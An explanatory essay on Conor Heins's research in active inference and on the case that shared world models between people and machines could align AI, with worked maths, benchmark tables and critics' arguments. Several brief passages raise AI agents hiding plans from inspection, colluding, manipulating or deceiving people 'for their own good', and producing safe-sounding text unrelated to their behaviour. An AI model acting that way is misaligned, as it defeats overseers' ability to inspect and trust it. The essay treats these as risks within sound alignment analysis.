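# Conor Heins on active inference and multi-agent systems as a frame for AI alignment

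## Conor Heins's work and the basics of active inference

Conor Heins is a researcher who studies how groups, from schools of fish to networks of artificial agents, come to act together. Most of that work rests on active inference, a theory that agents perceive and act to keep their observations in line with an internal model of the world. It began as a theory of the brain, and some proponents now offer it as an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They argue that if people and machines shared parts of such a model, they could understand each other and coordinate safely. Most explicit statements of this argument come from one white paper, *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* by Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022). Heins is the eighth of its twenty authors, so we can't infer from the paper which claims he would defend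 on his own.

### Career and public record

Heins trained as a neuroscientist. His alumni page at IMPRS-QBEE, a Max Planck doctoral school, is titled *Dr. Conor Heins* and lists a bachelor's degree from Swarthmore College in 2015, then two years at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, then a master's program at Göttingen that ended in 2019. An undated student profile from the University of Göttingen, *Conor Heins*, describes laboratory work on neurons in rats and aggression in mice, and an interest in using neuroscience findings to design better neural networks.

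Heins moved into collective behavior in 2019, when he began his doctorate in Iain Couzin's department at the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior in Konstanz. The thesis has six chapters, each a peer-reviewed publication. According to the abstract in the institute's *Doctoral defense by Conor Heins* (2024), they range from the mathematics of the theory to simulations of opinion dynamics and collective motion.

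Heins was by then also working for VERSES AI, a start-up that all twenty of the white paper's authors listed as an affiliation. The University of Konstanz's *Conor Heins, Maching Learning Researcher at VERSES* describes his job as developing biologically inspired alternatives to the now-dominant machine learning methods. *Conor Heins*, a machine-compiled bibliography on csauthors.net, includes engineering work such as pymdp (2022), a software library for building active-inference agents, and AXIOM (2025), a system that learns to play games in minutes.

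In a press release of June 18, 2026, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it intended to end its AI research and development, citing limited capital, market conditions, the state of its product and the time it would need to reach revenue. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who originated the theory and the white paper's first author, resigned as chief science officer. Heins's name does not appear in the release. In October 2026 Heins published a single-author paper on fish schools, *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (Heins, 2026), listing his affiliations as "Independent Researcher" and Couzin's department. Neither document gives a date or reason for his departure from VERSES.

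Heins's public record on AI alignment is thin and consists of co-authored papers, most importantly the white paper. No talk or essay on the subject by Heins alone appears to be public. Heins also gave a podcast interview, Active Inference Insights' *Collective Behaviour, Attention, Intelligence* (2024), but its published description mentions only what we can learn from models of groups about their members and the group as a whole, not alignment.

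### How an agent forms a belief

An active-inference agent can't observe the state of the world directly, so it has to infer that state from its observations. It does this with a generative model, an internal probability model of how hidden states of the world cause what it observes. The model combines a prior, p(s), which gives the probability of each hidden state s before any evidence, with a likelihood, p(o | s), which gives the probability of an observation o if the world is in state s.

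An animal's food is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The animal catches a scent on its left. Its model gives that scent a probability of 0.8 if the food is on the left and 0.2 if the food is on the right. Bayes's rule multiplies each prior, 0.5, by its likelihood to get 0.4 and 0.1, then divides both by their sum, 0.5. The animal should now believe that the food is on the left with probability 0.8 and on the right with probability 0.2.

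With two states this is easy arithmetic. With millions of combinations of states nobody can compute the sum in the last step, and that is where variational free energy comes in. It is a score that an agent can work out for any candidate belief q(s) without knowing the sum:

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s)] − Σ q(s) ln p(o | s)

The first sum is the belief's complexity, or how far it has moved from the prior. The second sum is its accuracy, or how well it accounts for what the agent observed. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy, and lower is better. For the animal's correct belief, complexity is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. Accuracy is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Free energy is therefore about 0.69.

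| Belief (left, right) | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 (ignore the scent) | 0 | −0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.8, 0.2 (Bayes's rule) | 0.19 | −0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1, 0 (jump to certainty) | 0.69 | −0.22 | 0.92 |

If an animal ignores the scent, its complexity is zero because its beliefs don't change, but those beliefs explain the evidence badly. Becoming certain after one sniff explains the evidence well but makes complexity high, because the animal's beliefs have moved so far. In this example, the two mistakes happen to give the same free energy.

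The lowest value, 0.69, is −ln 0.5, where 0.5 is the probability the model gave to the scent. Statisticians call this negative logarithm the surprise of an observation, and it measures how improbable the observation was under the model. Free energy is never smaller than surprise, and exceeds it by exactly the distance between the agent's belief and the correct one (0.22 in the two bad rows). So an agent that keeps adjusting its belief to lower its free energy ends up at or near the Bayesian answer, even when it cannot calculate that answer directly.

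How far a belief should move also depends on precision, which is confidence expressed as the inverse of variance. Suppose an agent expects a room to be at 20 degrees, with a variance of 4, and a thermometer with a variance of 1 reads 26. The precisions are 0.25 and 1, so the reading gets four times the weight of the expectation and the new estimate is 24.8. Precision is part of the agent's model, and it can be wrong. An agent that trusts its thermometer too much will change its estimate in response to noise, while one that trusts it too little will hardly update at all. The same holds when the evidence is another agent's report of what it believes.

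### How a goal enters

So far the agent only watches. But there are two ways to bring a model and its observations into agreement, and the second is to act, so that the observations change. To choose among plans the agent needs a score for observations it has not made yet, and this is expected free energy:

G(plan) = −(expected information gain) − (expected log preference)

Again, lower is better. The information gain of a plan is how far its observations would move the agent's beliefs, on average. In the example, before the animal sniffs, a single sniff has an expected information gain of 0.19, because either result would shift its belief from even odds to four to one. An agent built this way will put effort into finding things out without a separate bonus for curiosity.

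The other term contains the goal, which is written into the generative model as a prior preference, an outcome the agent expects to observe. A hungry animal "expects" to be fed, and it picks plans that would make this happen. If it literally believed it was about to eat, it would have no reason to look for food. The usual discrete-state software avoids this problem by using the preference only to score plans and leaving it out of perception. In the supplement to the fish-school paper, Heins gives the example of a preference for shade. The preference is a bell curve of light levels around a dark target, and a heading scores well if the light it should lead to falls close to that curve.

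This looks like reward under another name, and it partly is. Anyone with a reward function can turn it into a prior preference by giving higher-reward outcomes a higher probability. If the information term is then the same for every plan, the agent makes the same choices as one that maximizes expected reward. The two come apart when some plans teach the agent more than others. Say the animal's preference is 0.9 for eating and 0.1 for going hungry, and it has a choice of two patches:

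- The first patch is certain to hold food. Going there teaches the animal nothing, and G is −ln 0.9, about 0.11.
- The second holds food with probability 0.9, and a visit settles whether it does. The expected log preference is −0.33, the information gain is 0.33, and G is 0.

A reward maximizer that cares only about this meal goes to the first patch. The active-inference agent goes to the second and accepts a one-in-ten chance of hunger, partly because its preference allows for some chance of going hungry. If the preference is sharpened to 0.999 against 0.001, the agent chooses the safe first patch, where G is near zero, over the risky second one, where G is about 0.37. A soft preference helps safety by giving the agent less reason to drive one quantity to its extreme, but the agent may also gamble with something people care about because the gamble is informative. How much it will gamble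 depends on numbers that a designer has to choose or the agent has to learn, and the formula doesn't ensure that the preference is a good one.

### Where an agent ends

A system's inside can only be said to model its outside if there is a boundary between them. In this theory, that boundary is a Markov blanket, the set of states that, once known, make the inside statistically independent of the outside. The blanket has a sensory part, through which the outside affects the inside, and an active part, through which the inside affects the outside. In a simple thermostat, the temperature reading and the heater setting form something like a Markov blanket. If you know both, learning the room's true temperature tells you nothing more about what is happening in the control circuit.

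Even the thermostat may fail this condition if it has a memory of earlier readings, because the memory holds information about the room that a single noisy reading lacks. The program of IWAI (2022), the field's annual workshop, lists a talk on a related difficulty by Miguel Aguilera, Ángel Poc-López, Heins and Christopher Buckley, *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*. The out-of-equilibrium case matters because living things, which stay alive by burning energy, are always in that state.

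### Describing a system and building one

Active inference as described so far could be read as a design for a machine or as a way of looking at things that already exist. Writers in the field move freely between the two readings, but Heins keeps them apart. So does the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *free energy principle*, which treats active inference both as an explanatory theory and as an agent architecture that competes with reinforcement learning (training a system by reward).

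The descriptive reading goes back to the free-energy principle, the claim that systems which persist can be described as minimizing variational free energy. The mathematics supports a narrower claim than the common shorthand "everything that lasts is doing inference", which the abstract of Heins's thesis comes close to when it mentions inference in "systems at all scales". Heins's 2026 paper presents the principle as a question about the conditions under which such a description works, and the standard derivation needs several. The system has to settle into a steady statistical pattern and have a Markov blanket. For each state of the blanket, the average state of the inside also has to determine the average state of the outside, so that an observer can read the first as a belief about the second. This last condition fails if two blanket states have the same average inside but different average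 outsides.

Even when the conditions hold, the result is only an "as if" description. The fish in Heins's October paper follow simple rules about light and neighbors and compute no probabilities, yet Heins argues that one can describe the school as estimating where the water gets darker. Heins uses similar language in a statement of interests on the IMPRS-QBEE page, referring to "apparent teleology" and to how far complex systems "can be described as" trying to infer and intervene. On this reading, a preference is only a summary of where a system tends to end up, in the sense that a marble "prefers" the bottom of a bowl. The description would fit a stable tyranny of people over machines, or machines over people, as well as it would fit a stable partnership between them, so the fact that a system minimizes free energy is no evidence that it is safe.

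When people build an agent, they choose its generative model, or at least the model's form. In a small agent of the kind people write with pymdp, the prior preference is a short list of numbers that an engineer can read and change. This is the basis of the argument, which the wiki entry reports, that active-inference agents have more explicit and interpretable beliefs than other kinds of agent. The advantage is real for small models, but it shrinks if a large neural network learns the likelihood, because the network's weights are opaque. It also depends on the machine actually running on the generative model, and the most capable AI systems of 2026 are language models, which nobody built this way. One could still describe a language model as if it had beliefs and preferences of this kind, but the numbers would be part of the observer's description, and editing them would not change the language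 model.

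## The argument for shared models as a route to alignment, and its critics

The case for shared models starts from Friston and colleagues' forecast that advanced AI will be a network in which people, robots, sensors and software each have a model of the world and share what they infer, rather than the single machine people usually imagine. Their evidence comes mostly from biology, where slime molds navigate as a colony and cells coordinate to build a body. They conclude that AI should grow by joining small intelligences into larger ones, and not merely by adding data and parameters to one system. The biological examples show that groups can solve problems their members can't, but not that the most capable machines have to be groups.

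### From shared models to shared goals

The paper uses a story about a dark room to explain why the members need a common model. A person alone in the room who feels a tail, then legs, then a trunk will work out that there is an elephant. Six people who each touch one part and call out what they feel will work this out faster, but only if they all have the concepts of tail, leg and trunk and words for them. Each person also has to separate what depends on where their own hand is from what is true of the room. With a common model, one agent can use another's conclusion as evidence without seeing the data behind it.

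Each message between machines would have to carry a probability estimate, a label for the part of the model it concerns, and the sender's location. Friston and colleagues point to a working group at IEEE, an engineering standards body, that was developing such a protocol.

They then move from understanding to goals. An active-inference agent tries to make its world predictable, and other agents are a large part of that world. Two agents with the same model can predict each other, so the authors expect interacting agents to end up with common models, or at least common parts of them. Alignment depends on their next claim, that "shared goals emerge from shared narratives", with shared models providing the narratives. The theory offers a reason for this, since prior preferences are part of the generative model and agents that shared a whole model would share its preferences too. But the authors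 ask agents to share only some parts of a model, and never say that those parts must include preferences.

Lastly, they claim that people could inspect such agents, unlike current AI systems, which they call "black boxes". An explicit model divides the world into distinct states, so an auditor could query it and trace how the agent reached a conclusion.

Friston and colleagues discuss alignment only in part of a short section on ethics, where they describe it as matching our values with those of "hypothetical conscious AI agents". This is narrower than the usual meaning, since an AI system could do harm without being conscious. They treat alignment as part of "sympathetic intelligence", the ability to share parts of a model, take another's perspective and understand the world similarly enough to coordinate. They want to avoid both a relationship like that of predator and prey and what they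 call "pathologies of alignment", such as the loss of a healthy diversity of perspectives.

They value diversity because agents that all know the same things have nothing to teach each other. In a footnote they cite simulations, co-authored by Heins, in which agents that prefer certain partners form echo chambers. So agents have to share enough of a model to understand each other but not so much that they all think alike, and the paper contains no method for finding that balance.

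The authors also concede that their approach doesn't remove the dangers of biased data or abuse of power. They write that these concerns "cannot be resolved through narrowly technical means" and will probably need social policies, regulation and ethical norms. A shared model may even make abuse of power worse, because whoever can edit it can change what everyone else takes for granted.

### The roadmap and AXIOM

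The paper ends with a roadmap of four stages. Current AI, including deep learning, is stage zero.

| Stage | What the AI would do | Proof of principle | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sentient | Act on explicit beliefs and seek information | Established | 6 months |
| 2. Sophisticated | Plan by asking what it would come to believe | Established | 1 year |
| 3. Sympathetic | Take the perspective of users and other AIs | Provisional | 2 years |
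| 4. Shared | Form a collective with people and other AIs | Aspirational | 8 years |

"Sentient" here means only that a system responds to its senses. The authors equate stage two with artificial general intelligence and stage four, roughly, with superintelligence. They cite four papers for the theory behind stage four, two of which Heins co-wrote.

Since the table lists the first two stages as already established in principle, the timeframes presumably refer to deployment. Even if we count from the revised version of January 2024, the first three timeframes had ended by January 2026. No active-inference system had become general AI by then, and today's leading language models belong to stage zero. VERSES has announced the end of its AI research, but for business reasons, so the decision isn't evidence for or against the theory.

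*AXIOM* (2025), with Heins as first author, is a better guide to how far explicit models had come. The paper's introduction concedes that applications of active inference had typically stayed within small tasks with carefully designed assumptions. AXIOM, the game-playing agent it presents, has four linked statistical models and no neural network:

- One model groups pixels into objects.
- Another sorts the objects into types.
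- A third holds a library of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing.
- The last predicts which motion and reward will follow when, say, a ball comes near a paddle.

Each model adds a component when its existing components explain an observation badly. Every 500 frames, the program also tries to merge similar components of the predictive model, so that it can generalize from a few missed balls and predict a loss of points whenever a ball reaches the bottom of the screen.

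Heins and co-authors tested AXIOM on ten simple games of their own design, which people can learn within minutes. They compared it with two deep reinforcement learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs of 10,000 steps. The last column is for a version of AXIOM that ignores information gain when it plans.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
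|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

The full version of AXIOM had a higher average than both BBF and DreamerV3 in six games, tied for the best in two, and came last in Cross and Drive. The paper's text describes the results more favorably, with AXIOM better or on par in every game. AXIOM was also much smaller, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

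The researchers could also inspect and correct AXIOM. In the game Impact, they plotted where it predicted losing points, which was the area where the player misses the ball. When they changed the objects' colors halfway through a run of Explode, AXIOM treated them as new kinds of object and its score dipped. They could prevent this by setting it to identify objects by shape alone.

The AXIOM experiments are evidence that people can read and adjust an explicit model, at least in games made of single-colored shapes. The team had to build in the basic assumptions about objects by hand, and it left harder games such as Atari and Minecraft to future work. AXIOM plays alone, so the experiments don't test whether agents could share such models.

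### Two more direct safety proposals

Two other papers, neither with Heins as an author, apply the theory to safety more directly. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a machine should infer the world model of the person it serves, even where that model differs from its own. The paper defines harm as how surprising the things that happen to a person are under that person's own model. An event the model gives a probability of 0.5 counts as 0.69 units of harm, and one with a probability of 0.1 counts as 2.3. The machine's only built-in preference is to keep harm low, a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm.

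This definition works only if a person's model includes what they want as well as what they have learned to expect. Otherwise, a prisoner who has got used to bad food would count as unharmed because the food no longer surprises them. The authors acknowledge that empathy alone doesn't make a machine safe, because an adversary could use a good model of people to manipulate them. Even a benevolent machine might deceive people for their own good. The proposal also needs agents that can represent others whose models differ from their own. That ability is central to stage three of the roadmap, but in a version of the paper that came out after AXIOM, Da Costa and colleagues write that it "remains to be developed".

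Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, proposes writing an agent's beliefs and preferences as ordinary sentences, which a language model would read and update. Agents would form a hierarchy, with human values at the top and preferences passing downward. Wen reports no experiments, but criticizes standard active inference, arguing that in complex environments, preferences in the form of numerical matrices are no more transparent than a neural network's weights. If so, a large model would be hard to inspect even without a neural network. Sentences are easier to read, but they may not describe what drives the system. Wen warns that models trained on written principles may learn to produce safe-sounding text that has little to do with their behavior, and the same could happen with the sentences in Wen's proposed system.

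### Whether physics supports the design

Friston and colleagues present their plan as a design from first principles, meaning the physics of things that persist. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, criticizes that foundation in a LessWrong post, *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). Byrnes accepts that the cortex builds a predictive model, but objects to the free-energy principle as a theory of everything the brain does. The post is about theories of the brain, not the white paper.

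Byrnes argues that the free energy principle is a tautology, as Friston himself accepts, so whatever it implies follows just as well from the premise that an organism keeps itself intact. Because the principle applies equally to bacteria, Byrnes finds it an odd place to start explaining human brains. Byrnes also argues that it tends to make simple things harder to understand, such as what a thermostat will do if its spring sticks or if the heater can come on only once an hour. Someone who thinks of the thermostat as a feedback controller can easily work this out, but would struggle if they thought of it as "predicting" a constant temperature. Byrnes also objects that grouping thermostats with weather-forecasting computers hides what is special about a system that builds an explicit model and plans with it.

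These arguments matter for alignment because a principle that holds for every system that lasts gives no reason to prefer networks over single machines, or readable models over opaque ones.

Roman Leventov, who writes about alignment from an active inference perspective, responded within days in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023). Leventov argues that the principle's generality is useful for alignment because nobody knows what architecture the first general AI will have. Leventov also distinguishes the principle from active inference, which makes further assumptions about how agents choose, and prefers to treat active inference as inspired by the principle rather than derived from it. This defends active inference as a way to build agents, but gives up the claim that physics provides a reason to build them that way.

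In the comments under Byrnes's post, a defender whom another reader identifies as Jeff Beck argues that the point of the principle is to define an agent precisely enough to check the definition for contradictions. Byrnes replies that someone who fully understood a robot's algorithm could predict the robot's behavior without defining its beliefs.

A separate dispute, about physics rather than alignment, is over when the free energy principle applies. The principle requires a Markov blanket, and its proponents had argued that blankets emerge from sparse coupling. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) defines sparse coupling as the condition that no state is influenced by all the others. Miguel Aguilera, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley then showed that sparse coupling doesn't guarantee a blanket. The last three also co-wrote the white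 paper, so this criticism came partly from inside the field.

A simple chain shows how the guarantee fails. The outside pushes the boundary, the boundary pushes the inside, and nothing pushes back:

- outside: dx/dt = −x + noise
- boundary: db/dt = −b + x + noise
- inside: dm/dt = −m + b + noise

The outside never affects the inside directly. If all three noises are equally strong and x has a variance of 1, the covariance between outside and inside settles at 1/4. The boundary's current value accounts for 7/24, which leaves −1/24, a correlation of about −0.04. A Markov blanket requires this remainder to be zero, but the inside still carries traces of earlier boundary values that can't be recovered from the current one. If neighbors influenced each other equally in both directions, and the system stayed stable, the remainder would be zero.

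Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, respond to the critics without disputing the general result. They work out exactly when coupling produces a blanket in systems whose long-run distribution is Gaussian (a bell curve), and leave the question of whether realistic systems qualify to future work. Ramstead and colleagues (2022), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, reply more boldly that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones.

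The outcome matters more for the claim that a whole network of people and machines is itself an agent than for building individual agents, where an engineer can decide what a program reads and writes. Friston and colleagues expect superintelligence to emerge from "dense interactions", but a densely connected network may not be sparse enough for these results to apply.

### Agents that agree and still compete

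In December 2024 Byrnes added the objection that people can want something without expecting it, or the reverse. The usual software avoids this problem by keeping preferences separate from expectations. Byrnes would welcome that separation, having argued in the comments that mixing desires with beliefs invites wishful thinking. But it weakens the case for shared models, because two agents can then share every belief about the world and still want different things.

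Leventov defends the opposite view in *Goal alignment without alignment on epistemology, ethics, and science is futile* (2023), arguing that in active inference, goals are only tentative predictions within a plan. If people and AIs agreed on the facts, how the world works, and how to reason about evidence and ethics, they should arrive at the same plans, and goal alignment would "take care of itself".

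A commenter called winstonne replied with a counterexample in which an agent and its exact copy are in a place with only enough food for one. They have the same model and the same preference, but each wants itself to eat, so they have to compete. Knowing each other's minds only helps each predict the other's next move. Leventov conceded that this was "a valid caveat".

The best remaining defense is that Leventov's shared model includes ethics. Two agents with the same ethical theory might agree to draw lots for the food and accept the result. But their agreement would then depend on the ethical theory, and getting a machine to adopt a good one is the alignment problem again. Leventov thinks researchers would first need a robust theory that unites ethics with epistemology and rationality.

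Competition also threatens the promise that people could inspect these agents, since the two hungry copies would have a reason to hide their plans. In another essay, *Properties of current AIs and some predictions of the evolution of AI*, Leventov argues that agents would have no reason to keep secret beliefs if their success depended only on the beliefs they state openly. But they might collude if the system were not a stable equilibrium, that is, if some agents could gain by changing their strategy. Leventov leaves open whether such a stable system is possible.

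A newer criticism is that reasoning together may not produce agreement. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) argues that much thinking about alignment relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", roughly the assumption that rational discussion leads people to the same conclusions, and explores an approach to AI safety without it. The paper criticizes alignment thinking in general, especially on forums such as LessWrong, rather than active inference, but it does challenge Leventov's view that common methods and facts should lead to common plans. The criticism applies less to Friston and colleagues, because they want diverse perspectives to survive, but they still need some way for agents to live with disagreements about goals.

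### What active inference adds to reinforcement learning

Some critics doubt that active inference adds much to reinforcement learning, or to control as inference, which turns rewards into probabilities and treats choosing an action as inference. Defenders of active inference accept much of the overlap. Friston and colleagues call Bayesian reinforcement learning a special case of active inference in which the agent has a precise preference about only one outcome, reward. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Beck says that in a standard planning problem either kind of agent can be translated into the other with a suitable reward function and inference algorithm.

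Beck still sees a possible safety advantage. Researchers could record what people do and what happens as a result, then train an agent to reproduce that pattern. After that, they could ask the agent for slightly better outcomes while keeping the mix of actions the same, which should rule out drastic measures. Byrnes likes the aim but doubts the method, because much of what people do, such as brainstorming, is invisible to an observer, and innovation means doing things that are not in the record.

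According to Wen, Millidge, who has worked on both approaches, wrote in a 2024 retrospective that the main benefit of active inference comes instead from structured models, which allow more efficient inference than training an unstructured neural network by gradient descent. A reinforcement learner could use such models too.

The AXIOM results fit that view fairly well. AXIOM's only preference is for game reward, so only the information-gain term distinguishes its planning from ordinary reward-seeking. Without that term, its average score was higher in eight of the ten games. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but in Cross and Drive, removing the term moves AXIOM from last place to ahead of both rivals. Heins and co-authors explain that curiosity can draw the agent toward informative situations in which it loses points.

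Removing the merging step that simplifies the model's structure hurt performance far more in some games, with the average falling from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. Some of the benefit of merging is due to active inference, since AXIOM uses expected free energy to decide which merges to keep. The comparison may also understate the value of curiosity, because the researchers designed the games so that success wouldn't depend on difficult exploration.

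## Simulations and experiments on agents that share beliefs

The white paper's plan depends on agents being able to use one another's conclusions. Heins has co-written four simulation studies that bear on whether they can. The agents send each other probabilities in only one of these studies, and in the other three they draw their own conclusions from what their neighbors do.

### Pooling beliefs

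Suppose two lookouts are trying to work out whether a fox is behind a hedge. They consider the same two hypotheses, fox and no fox, and start at even odds. One hears a rustle, the other finds a track, and each moves to a probability of 0.8, or odds of four to one. If the rustle and the track are independent evidence, the lookouts can multiply their odds to get sixteen to one, a probability of about 0.94. Both are now more confident than either was alone, and neither had to describe the evidence.

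If both lookouts heard the same rustle, there is only one piece of evidence, so the right answer is still 0.8. But they send the same messages as before, and if they multiply their odds, they will again arrive at 0.94. Belief sharing keeps messages short by leaving out the evidence, so the receiver can't tell whether a message is based on new evidence.

### Three lookouts and a predator

*Federated inference and belief sharing* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2024), on which Heins is the third of eleven authors, simulates three agents that share beliefs. The agents sit back to back, each seeing about a third of the horizon, while a visitor circles them. They have to work out which of nine locations the visitor is in, whether it is near or far, and whether it is a friend or a predator. They can tell a friend from a predator only up close. At every step, each agent broadcasts its probabilities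 for all three questions and receives a blend of the others' broadcasts, in which more confident agents have more influence.

The same eight-step scene was simulated with and without communication. When the agents could communicate, the third agent worked out the visitor's location by step three from what the others reported, whereas without communication it became sure only at step five, when the visitor came into view. Communication lowered the agents' free energy almost throughout, but the first agent, which had seen the visitor from the start, did slightly worse at one step, apparently because the others distracted it.

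Further simulations examined where the common language comes from. A "child" saw and heard the same things as its parent but started without knowing what any signal meant. It had learned the code almost completely after 32 episodes. When children replaced all the parents one by one, the code survived nearly intact. In another run, three agents started with random codes and had largely converged by about 128 episodes. They ended up with a separate word for every location except two neighboring ones, which shared a word. Their language differed from the one in the earlier runs, so the two groups could not have understood each other.

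The last experiment is closer to the outcome hoped for in the white paper. One agent knew the language but had to learn to interpret what it saw. It caught up with two experienced agents in about 64 episodes when it could hear them talking, but still lacked the skill after 512 episodes when it couldn't.

Agents can learn from each other's reports and invent the words for them, but these agents didn't have to invent the concepts. In the runs where a language emerged, all three already divided the world into the same locations, distances and dispositions, and each kind of belief had its own channel. The agents chose where to look purely to gain information, and they could disagree only about facts. The simulation therefore supports the white paper's claims about understanding but doesn't test its claim about shared goals.

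### Counting the same belief twice

Friston and colleagues kept the agents from hearing themselves, so that no agent would count its own belief twice. However, an agent's belief can still come back to it a step later through what the others report. Friston and colleagues also acknowledge that their agents take on each other's priors as well as each other's evidence, and compare the result to a "hive mind".

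Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024), in *Belief sharing*, show how agents can become more confident by sharing beliefs even when they exchange no new information. All six authors worked at VERSES, and Heins isn't among them. Under the simplest sharing rule, each agent multiplies its own odds by the other's at every step. If two agents begin with the same belief and see nothing new, each exchange squares their odds. A belief of 0.55 rises to 0.60, 0.69, 0.83 and then 0.96 over four exchanges.

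In the first simulation, two agents began with a weak belief that an object was in one of two places. They could not move to where they could check, but they grew steadily more certain anyway. In the second, four agents began with a strong but false belief about where the object was. All of them eventually went there and saw nothing, but each gave more weight to the other three's reports than to its own observations, so they kept the false belief.

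The proposed remedy is for agents to share their likelihoods, meaning how strongly the latest observation favors each hypothesis, but not their priors. Both problems disappeared when agents did this. In ordinary searches, agents that shared likelihoods found the object about as often as agents that shared whole beliefs, and both did better than agents that didn't communicate. At least on this small task, sharing only likelihoods protects against a bad start but doesn't otherwise improve on sharing whole beliefs.

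The scheme also doesn't account for two agents hearing the same rustle. Both will send the same likelihood, and the receiver will count it twice, because the scheme treats every other agent as an independent source of evidence. To fix that, agents would have to report where their evidence came from.

### How much to trust the neighbors

The white paper cites echo-chamber simulations from *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference* (Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues, 2022, with Heins as last author), which models a small social network loosely based on Twitter. Each agent has to decide which of two incompatible ideas is true. At every step, it posts one of two hashtags and reads one neighbor's latest post. It can't read the neighbor's beliefs directly, so it infers them from the post.

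The agents have a built-in epistemic confirmation bias, which means they assume that those who agree with them are better informed. An agent seeking information therefore turns to those who already agree with it, so its curiosity narrows its views instead of broadening them.

They ran 100 simulations of 15 agents for each combination of bias and network density, and measured polarization as the gap between the most and least convinced agents at the end. The bias increased polarization in well-connected networks, but density mattered more. Sparse networks split into camps at every level of bias tested, because agents with few neighbors had little chance to hear the other side. Polarization also rose when agents formed habits of reading the same neighbors.

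It is less clear whether agents polarize less when they expect their neighbors to change their minds often. According to the paper's discussion, this expectation counteracts polarization because it prompts agents to keep checking on everyone. But in the reported results, it was associated with more polarization when bias was low and made no visible difference when bias was high.

Neither idea in this model is true, and the agents observe only each other, so the simulations can show a group splitting but not a group getting something wrong. The authors also warn that their findings may not hold for larger networks. *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers* (Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch, 2018) gives some reason for that caution, though it used a different kind of model. It found that echo chambers can form even among Bayesian agents that make no errors, so making each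 agent a better reasoner wouldn't be enough to prevent them. Larger networks encouraged echo chambers, and truthful broadcasts to everyone reduced them without eliminating them.

*Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS in 2024) also deals with the right amount of trust, in this case each agent's trust in its own senses. Most models of flocks and schools give each animal explicit rules, such as "turn toward distant neighbors". In this model, each simulated animal has only an expectation about how far away its neighbors should be. It estimates their average distance in four sectors of its visual field and turns to bring what it sees closer to what it expects, heading toward the others when they are too far away and veering off when they are too close. Groups of 50 such agents traveled together, circled a common center or milled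 about in disorder, depending on how reliable each agent took its senses to be.

In a second experiment, the researchers told only some members of a group of 30 about a target. They counted a trial as a success if the group reached the target within 15 seconds without breaking up. Groups with more informed members did better. For a given number of informed members, groups did best when agents gave moderate weight to what their neighbors were doing. When that weight was too high, agents responded too little to the few that knew about the target, and when it was too low, the informed members left the rest behind.

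The authors describe the work as a proof of concept, and they didn't fit the model to real animals. Its agents never exchange beliefs, and the uninformed ones have no other destination they prefer. But agents in any belief-sharing network will also have to balance following others against trusting themselves, and the best balance in the model depended on the situation.

### When agents want different things

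*An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Demekas, Heins and Klein, 2023) is the only one of Heins's four studies in which the agents' interests conflict. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player gets 4 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, and 1 for cooperating with a defector. Each agent sees the result of every round and learns what tends to follow from each of its moves.

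At first, each agent treats the other's move as a coin toss, so the expected payoff is 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. Their score also includes a bonus for outcomes they can't predict, worth 0.69 for a coin toss. The totals are therefore 2.69 and 3.69, and both defect. As they keep defecting, each learns that defection leads to mutual defection, and the score for defecting falls toward 2. Once each agent puts the chance of exploiting the other below about one in seven, cooperating scores higher, and both try it.

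They then alternate for a while, because neither has learned what happens if it defects after a round of cooperation. Once they learn that this also ends in mutual defection, they cooperate permanently. The whole process takes about one and a half times as long as the opening stretch of defection. An agent that cared only about its expected payoff in the next round would never reach this point, because its expected payoff from defecting would always be slightly more than 2.

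The agents cooperate because they are identical and choose without randomness, so they always make the same move. Each learns that it can't exploit an opponent that always does the same as it does. The result is therefore less encouraging for the two hungry copies in the objection about goals than it first appears.

Letting one agent learn faster broke the symmetry between the two. The fast learner tries cooperating while the slow one is still defecting, and gets the worst payoff. It learns that cooperation leads to a bad payoff, while the slow learner learns that defection leads to a good one. Unless they happen to cooperate in the same round, they can stay stuck in mutual defection indefinitely. Similar learning rates generally help, though the pattern is irregular. Some randomness in the agents' choices also helps, because it gives them more chances to cooperate at the same time.

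I think this is the most informative of the four studies for alignment. The agents that got stuck had the same model of the game, starting beliefs and payoffs as the ones that succeeded. A difference in learning speed was enough to change the outcome. The study didn't test whether talking would have helped, since the agents only saw each other's moves.

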